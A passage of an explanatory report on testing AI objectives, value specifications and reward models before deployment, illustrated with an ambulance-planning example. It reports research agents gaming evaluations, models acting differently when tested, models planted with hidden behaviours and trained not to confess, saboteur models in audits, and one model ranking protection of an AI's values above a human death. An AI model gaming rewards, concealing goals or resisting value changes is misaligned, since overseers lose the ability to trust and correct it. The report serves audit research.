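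The tenfold rate depends as much on the slope as on the gap between countries. With b₁ − b₂ = 2.3, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 10, but a slope of 0.5 gives 100. A model whose choices barely respond to the number of people saved will therefore appear to value nationalities very unequally, even if its preference between countries is mild. Analysts should report the slope with the rate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes a related check that saving more members of the same group receives a higher utility.

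It is also unclear how much these utilities guide what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behavior.

### How context and question format change the rates

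Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they reworded the question, translated it or put unrelated text before it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task, giving five models the same kind of choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing.

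The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, which ranked above owing it. Individual ranks and exchange rates were much less stable. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and at least 22 times the lowest for a tenth of pairs.

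Those larger figures result partly from how Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate, which is one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set at zero. A pair that includes an outcome close to zero can therefore produce a huge ratio. Comparing lives with large sums of money avoids this problem, but the value of a life still varied by a factor of 1.89. None of these factors can be applied directly to GPT-4o's rate of ten to one, because that rate compares numbers of lives rather than utilities and GPT-4o was not among the five models. The study still undermines the idea that a model has a single exchange rate.

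It also shows that a neutral question is itself a context that can affect a model's answers. In a separate test that ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly altered 37% of one Llama model's comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output. All five models shifted toward countries in the Global North when they had no task and toward the Global South when writing a video script.

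For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. If a developer tested only news articles, a specification that put human life first would seem to be working.

The answers a test permits also affect its results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the ones they acted on in 3,000 written dilemmas, using 16 values drawn from Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec. When models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the largest Llama 3.1 model's two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions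 and the researchers ignored those answers. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them, because so few firm choices remained.

On the abstract questions, models declined to pick a side between 48% and 100% of the time. Forcing a choice turns all of those answers into apparent preferences. "Depends" can be the right answer, as it was for a member of the ambulance panel who wanted to know whether a helicopter covered the same valleys. Instead of discarding such an answer, an analyst should therefore ask what it depends on and check whether the specification mentions that condition.

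A third study varied the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had models judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on behalf of a person who had described their preferences. It tested whether a single dollar value for each item could explain all the answers, and found that it could not. The ambulance panel was inconsistent in a similar way, since its ratings implied a different weight from its choice of plan. Model answers are much cheaper to collect than a panel's, so an analyst can ask in several formats and report the range.

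### How developers have revised their specifications

OpenAI has replaced the versions of the Model Spec that both audits examined. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Zhang and colleagues tested a 2025 version with models that are also out of date, so their 9.7% figure doesn't describe the current document. The five contradictions that Xie and colleagues confirmed may or may not remain in it.

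The revision touches on several problems that the tests found. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it updates the account of which instructions take priority and adds a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. Models should still approach questions objectively by default, but users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so the vaccine essay would be a good case to run again. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style and acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

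Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in practice. He notes that the five values often conflict, so the document is still about trade-offs. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. He also notes that the rule on controlling an action's side effects moved from the top level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can. Such moves are worth checking for hidden value judgments because they alter a trade-off even if the rule's wording stays the same.

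Fewer rules could reduce contradictions while increasing ambiguity. Two detailed instructions can require incompatible actions, but a vague one like "act with care" rarely rules anything out, so graders have to rely more on their own interpretation. Researchers could easily test whether OpenAI's changes had this effect by having the same graders judge the same responses using the old document and then the new one.

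Developers around the world have begun to publish detailed specifications for their models, although little independent guidance exists on how to write them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). When Zhang and colleagues did their study, they considered the Model Spec the only such document available to the public. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a 37-page draft code in September 2026, intended to guide its models from 2027. Microsoft opened its draft to public consultation, and OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the balance it struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*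 (Constantin, 2026). The best time to run these tests is while a specification is still a draft, before any model has been trained on it.

### Turning a finding into a revised clause

A developer who finds a fault can work through these steps:

1. Save the scenario, the responses, the grades and the exact version of the document.
2. Try to write a response that complies. If one exists and the graders recognize it, leave the text alone and look at the training.
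3. If the text is at fault, put the trade-off to the people responsible for it. Show them cases on both sides of the line and find the point at which their answer changes.
4. Draft a clause that states when it applies, what the model should do and what it overrides. Add two examples from just either side of the line.
5. Check the clause against other rules with the same authority.
6. Have several graders assess the saved responses under the old text and the new, without telling them which is which. Agreement should rise on the disputed cases and not fall elsewhere.
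7. Write new scenarios that the drafters haven't seen, set them in the tasks the model will really do, and grade again.
8. Train or instruct a model with the new text and test its behavior, bearing in mind that some models act differently when they recognize a test.

The sixth step needs no training, so a developer can try many drafts cheaply. It can't show that a clause is right, because graders would agree perfectly even about what a bad rule requires, such as a rule to ignore the countryside. The seventh step needs many scenarios. With 1,000, a failure rate near 10% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point fall between two separate samples could easily be chance.

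The last step matters because a clear text doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions, but this didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

Suppose the ambulance service's graders disagree about whether (10, 0) complies. The managers decide they would give up at most three lives a year to have three rural crews. They replace the instruction about keeping an ambulance within everyone's reach with "Station three crews in the countryside unless this would lead to more than three extra deaths a year." Graders now agree that (7, 3) complies and (10, 0) doesn't.

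A new scenario then exposes a gap in the clause. If better vehicles let each city crew save 3.5 lives, (10, 0) saves 35 and (7, 3) saves 30.5. Stationing three crews in the countryside now saves 4.5 fewer lives, so the exception applies. One grader concludes that the planner should recommend (10, 0). Another prefers (8, 2), which saves 32, only three fewer than (10, 0) and therefore within the limit. The managers had never considered this case. They choose (8, 2) and rewrite the clause as "Station as many crews in the countryside as possible, up to three, without giving up more than three lives a year." Under this wording, the planner should recommend (7, 3) with the old vehicles and (8, 2) with the new ones, and the service can add both cases to the document as examples.

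## What inspection before deployment misses

An inspection can follow every step of a method and still miss most of the faults. For convex problems, ORACLE can bound how much it has left unexplored, but only for the quantities its user chose. The tests for reward models and written specifications offer no such bound, so developers who rely on them need to know how inspections fail and how to estimate what an inspection missed.

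### When the deployed optimizer is stronger

An inspector sees only the solutions that the test optimizer can find. A stronger optimizer may find higher-scoring solutions that people would reject. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine flawed reward functions, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing a video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and also recorded the true reward.

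In one traffic task, the aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. The network controlled cars trying to join a highway. Smaller networks merged them into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because the far more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck. An inspector who tested only the smaller networks would have seen normal merging and approved the reward function.

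Stronger optimization lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, the behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning. Training time also mattered, since one video-game proxy seemed harmless as the networks grew but lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

Four of the proxies measured the right attributes but gave one attribute the wrong weight, and only one of these proxies did harm as the neural networks grew. The other five measured the wrong attributes or covered only part of the road network, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest looking for missing attributes before adjusting the weights of those already included.

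Even where optimizing the proxy did harm, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so checking that they usually rise together would not have been enough. Pan and colleagues also tried detectors that compare a new network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

### How far to optimize a learned objective

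Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same problem in reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

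The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which means generating n responses and keeping the one that scores highest. For this method, the true score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the selected responses differ from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar, d(α − β log d).

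Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The table shows what happens as the number of responses grows.

| Responses to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

A developer who stops testing at 150 responses sees nothing but improvement. Yet choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from six.

Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. In this experiment, unlike in the traffic task, the amount of optimization mattered more than the language model's size.

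Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, so dropping the reward model does not remove overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

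√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimization brings no further gain and risks a decline. Tenfold more data therefore justifies raising K by only about 2.3. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well. By either formula, data buys safety slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

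Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used one reward model as the ground truth for another. Their curves therefore measure how badly a smaller model copies a larger one's values. If the larger model undervalues accuracy, a perfect copy will too, and the curve will show no decline.

To avoid this, a developer should inspect outputs produced with at least as much optimization as the deployed system will use, and preferably more. If the system will pick the best of 100 responses, the developer can read the best of 20,000. A developer deploying its strongest model can't test with a stronger one, but it can search for longer. The developer should then limit optimization in deployment to the range it has inspected, and inspect again whenever it upgrades the optimizer.

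### Fitting the objective to the test

A developer who finds a fault will usually fix it and run the test again. After several rounds the objective passes, but perhaps only because the developer has removed the faults that this test can show. All eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues for the 2021 driving study had worked this way, tuning their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they saw no blatant loopholes in the trained cars' behavior. But most of the functions they tested still ranked a crash above staying parked, so tuning had not fixed the exchange rates.

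*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested the practice in a small grid world. An agent has to keep itself fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one training setting, such as the learning rate, and ranked the functions again. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a function's success under one setting was almost useless for predicting its success under another.

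Next, they asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward function that would work wherever the food and water were. 83% of the functions rewarded the right behavior when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of 22 participants who tried several functions and settled on one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

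One participant gave the agent 0.5 points for each step when it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point when it was neither. This worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep collecting half a point, presumably because the agent risked getting thirsty on the long walk to the food. Most participants made a similar mistake. They rated how good each situation was without working out the total points over 200 steps, which is what the agent maximizes.

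The ambulance service could make the same mistake. Suppose the managers dislike (10, 0) and add a bonus of 1.1 points for each of the first three rural crews. A crew saves one fewer life in the countryside than in the city, so the bonus is just large enough to move the optimum to (7, 3), which satisfies the managers. When better vehicles let each city crew save 3.5 lives, the difference grows to 1.5 lives, which exceeds the bonus, and the optimizer returns to (10, 0). The managers had chosen a bonus that worked for one set of figures without deciding how many lives rural cover was worth.

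Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for revising a reward function after watching an agent. The designer may have learned something about what the task should achieve, or may be adjusting hints that are separate from the true reward. Managers who raise a bonus until the plan looks right have neither reason. The service should also hold back some cases, as machine-learning researchers do with test data, and use them only after it finishes revising. Once a held-back case has led to a revision, it is no longer an independent test.

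New cases are more useful if a program chooses them to expose disagreement, as He and Dragan did with driving scenes.

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves by writing a reward function, training a robot with it, looking at the results and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that a high score doesn't guarantee sensible behavior. Of 67 trained policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two absurd policies by hand, including one that hopped facing backward, and both scored about as well. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which an automated designer will exploit more thoroughly as it improves.

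### Judgments that look normal

Inspectors can easily spot a robot hopping backward, but video doesn't show how much force a robot applies. In the same study, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers rated success from videos of many tasks, and how closely their ratings matched the benchmark scores depended on what they could see. The correlation was 0.78 for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for tasks that assist patients. These figures are rough because there were only two raters. The remedy takes little effort. Before inspecting solutions, the analyst should list the quantities that matter and check that the inspectors can see each one.

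Some value judgments are visible only across many solutions. The UK liver score gave younger patients low priority, which people discovered only by comparing age groups. Suppose 10% of emergency calls from one ambulance district wait too long, compared with 12% from another. Each late call has a plausible explanation, such as traffic or a busy night, so reading calls individually won't reveal the gap. Comparing 100 calls from each district won't reveal it either, because the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 calls from each, the standard error falls to 0.44 points and the gap is clear. Inspectors should therefore calculate totals by age, place, income and any other grouping the data allow. With dozens of groupings, a few gaps will appear by chance, so they should check each one on fresh data.

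Value judgments that the inspectors share are even harder to find. If everyone on the review team lives in the city, a plan with no rural crews may not seem odd to any of them. AI reviewers can have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on research tasks. Without being told to cheat, the models gamed the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, compared with 2.9% for narrower ones.

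In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues allowed cheating, and AI reviewers that saw only the code and the scores missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases. Other AI models had confirmed those cases, so any trick that both groups overlooked would be missing from both counts. Huang and colleagues point this out and recommend recalculating results on data outside the agent's control. That catches false claims about performance, but to catch a shared value judgment, the team needs reviewers whom the judgment would disadvantage, such as rural residents or the patients who spotted the cap in the liver score.

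### Changes after deployment

A correct inspection can go out of date. The ambulance service may approve (10, 0) when a rural crew saves two lives a year, but (4, 6) becomes better once that figure passes three. The service can record this threshold in its approval, check the figure every year, and inspect the plan again if it reaches three. This covers only the changes that someone thought to track. Watching for inputs outside the tested range would catch some of the others, such as a new hospital or a flood that closes the rural roads.

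Language models are also harder to inspect because they may behave differently when they recognize a test. Developers are responding by making tests more realistic. In January 2026, Anthropic updated its automated auditing tool to make tests harder for models to recognize. In March, it described a way to measure how easily its test conversations can be distinguished from real use, and tried giving its automated auditor resources from real deployments. Monitoring after release is still necessary because tests can't include situations that nobody has encountered yet.

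### Planting faults to see how many inspectors find

A team that finds 12 faults doesn't know whether there were 12 or 100. One way to find out is to plant some faults without telling the inspectors and count how many the inspectors find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective of gaming its reward and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). A team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI investigators, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

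Sheshadri and colleagues expanded the idea to 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, agreeing with users who were wrong or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any were right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another AI model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside its usual chat format.

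These averages hide large differences. With ordinary conversation, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but agreement with mistaken users in only 17. Adding summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, helped it find the agreement with mistaken users in 41 attempts but distracted it from the concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

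These rates could be too high for real faults, because planted behaviors may leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually in training, and ten guesses is generous. They could also be too low, because these models had learned to conceal their behavior, unlike a reward model that simply overvalues long answers, and because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones outperform.

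A test of an inspection should also include systems with no planted faults, because an inspector who flags every system will catch every faulty one. Anthropic did this in a blind test of its pre-deployment audit, using three models trained to sabotage work and two normal ones. It concluded in its January 2026 report that such an audit can catch an overt saboteur. The test was basic, since the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection.

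The ambulance service could run a simpler version. A colleague secretly plants ten faults in copies of the planning model, such as deleting one district's calls or ignoring any wait beyond an hour. Using copies keeps the planted faults out of the real model. Suppose the inspectors find eight of the ten, along with 12 faults that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the inspectors have found about 80% of the real faults, so there are about 15 in total and about three remain. The colleague should plant both subtle and obvious faults and report the success rate for each kind.

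### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Two reviewers can produce an estimate without planting anything, provided they work separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 must be half of the total:

N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

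The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of faults in common. With five in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 24 faults, with seven unfound. With eight in common, it would be 15, with one unfound. The reviewers also have to decide what counts as the same fault. "No rural crews" and "ignores distance beyond 30 minutes" might be two faults or two descriptions of one.

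The calculation assumes that reviewers find faults independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the first found than one the first missed. This assumption often fails because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a model has 10 obvious faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 12 faults, 8.4 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 17 faults, with one or two unfound, when there are actually 40, with about 24 unfound.

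Similar training makes this worse. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study rated situations one at a time, so a second expert from the same group would probably have approved the first one's mistake. Two copies of one AI model are even worse, since they may agree on nearly everything, making the estimate of remaining faults close to zero. A fault that neither reviewer could notice has no effect on the estimate. Reviewers with different specialties can cause the opposite error. If one checks only the data and the other only the weights, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

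A service can reduce these problems by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, giving them all the same scope, and estimating obvious and subtle faults separately. When the reviewers have similar training, it should treat the estimated number of unfound faults as a minimum, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the search is complete.
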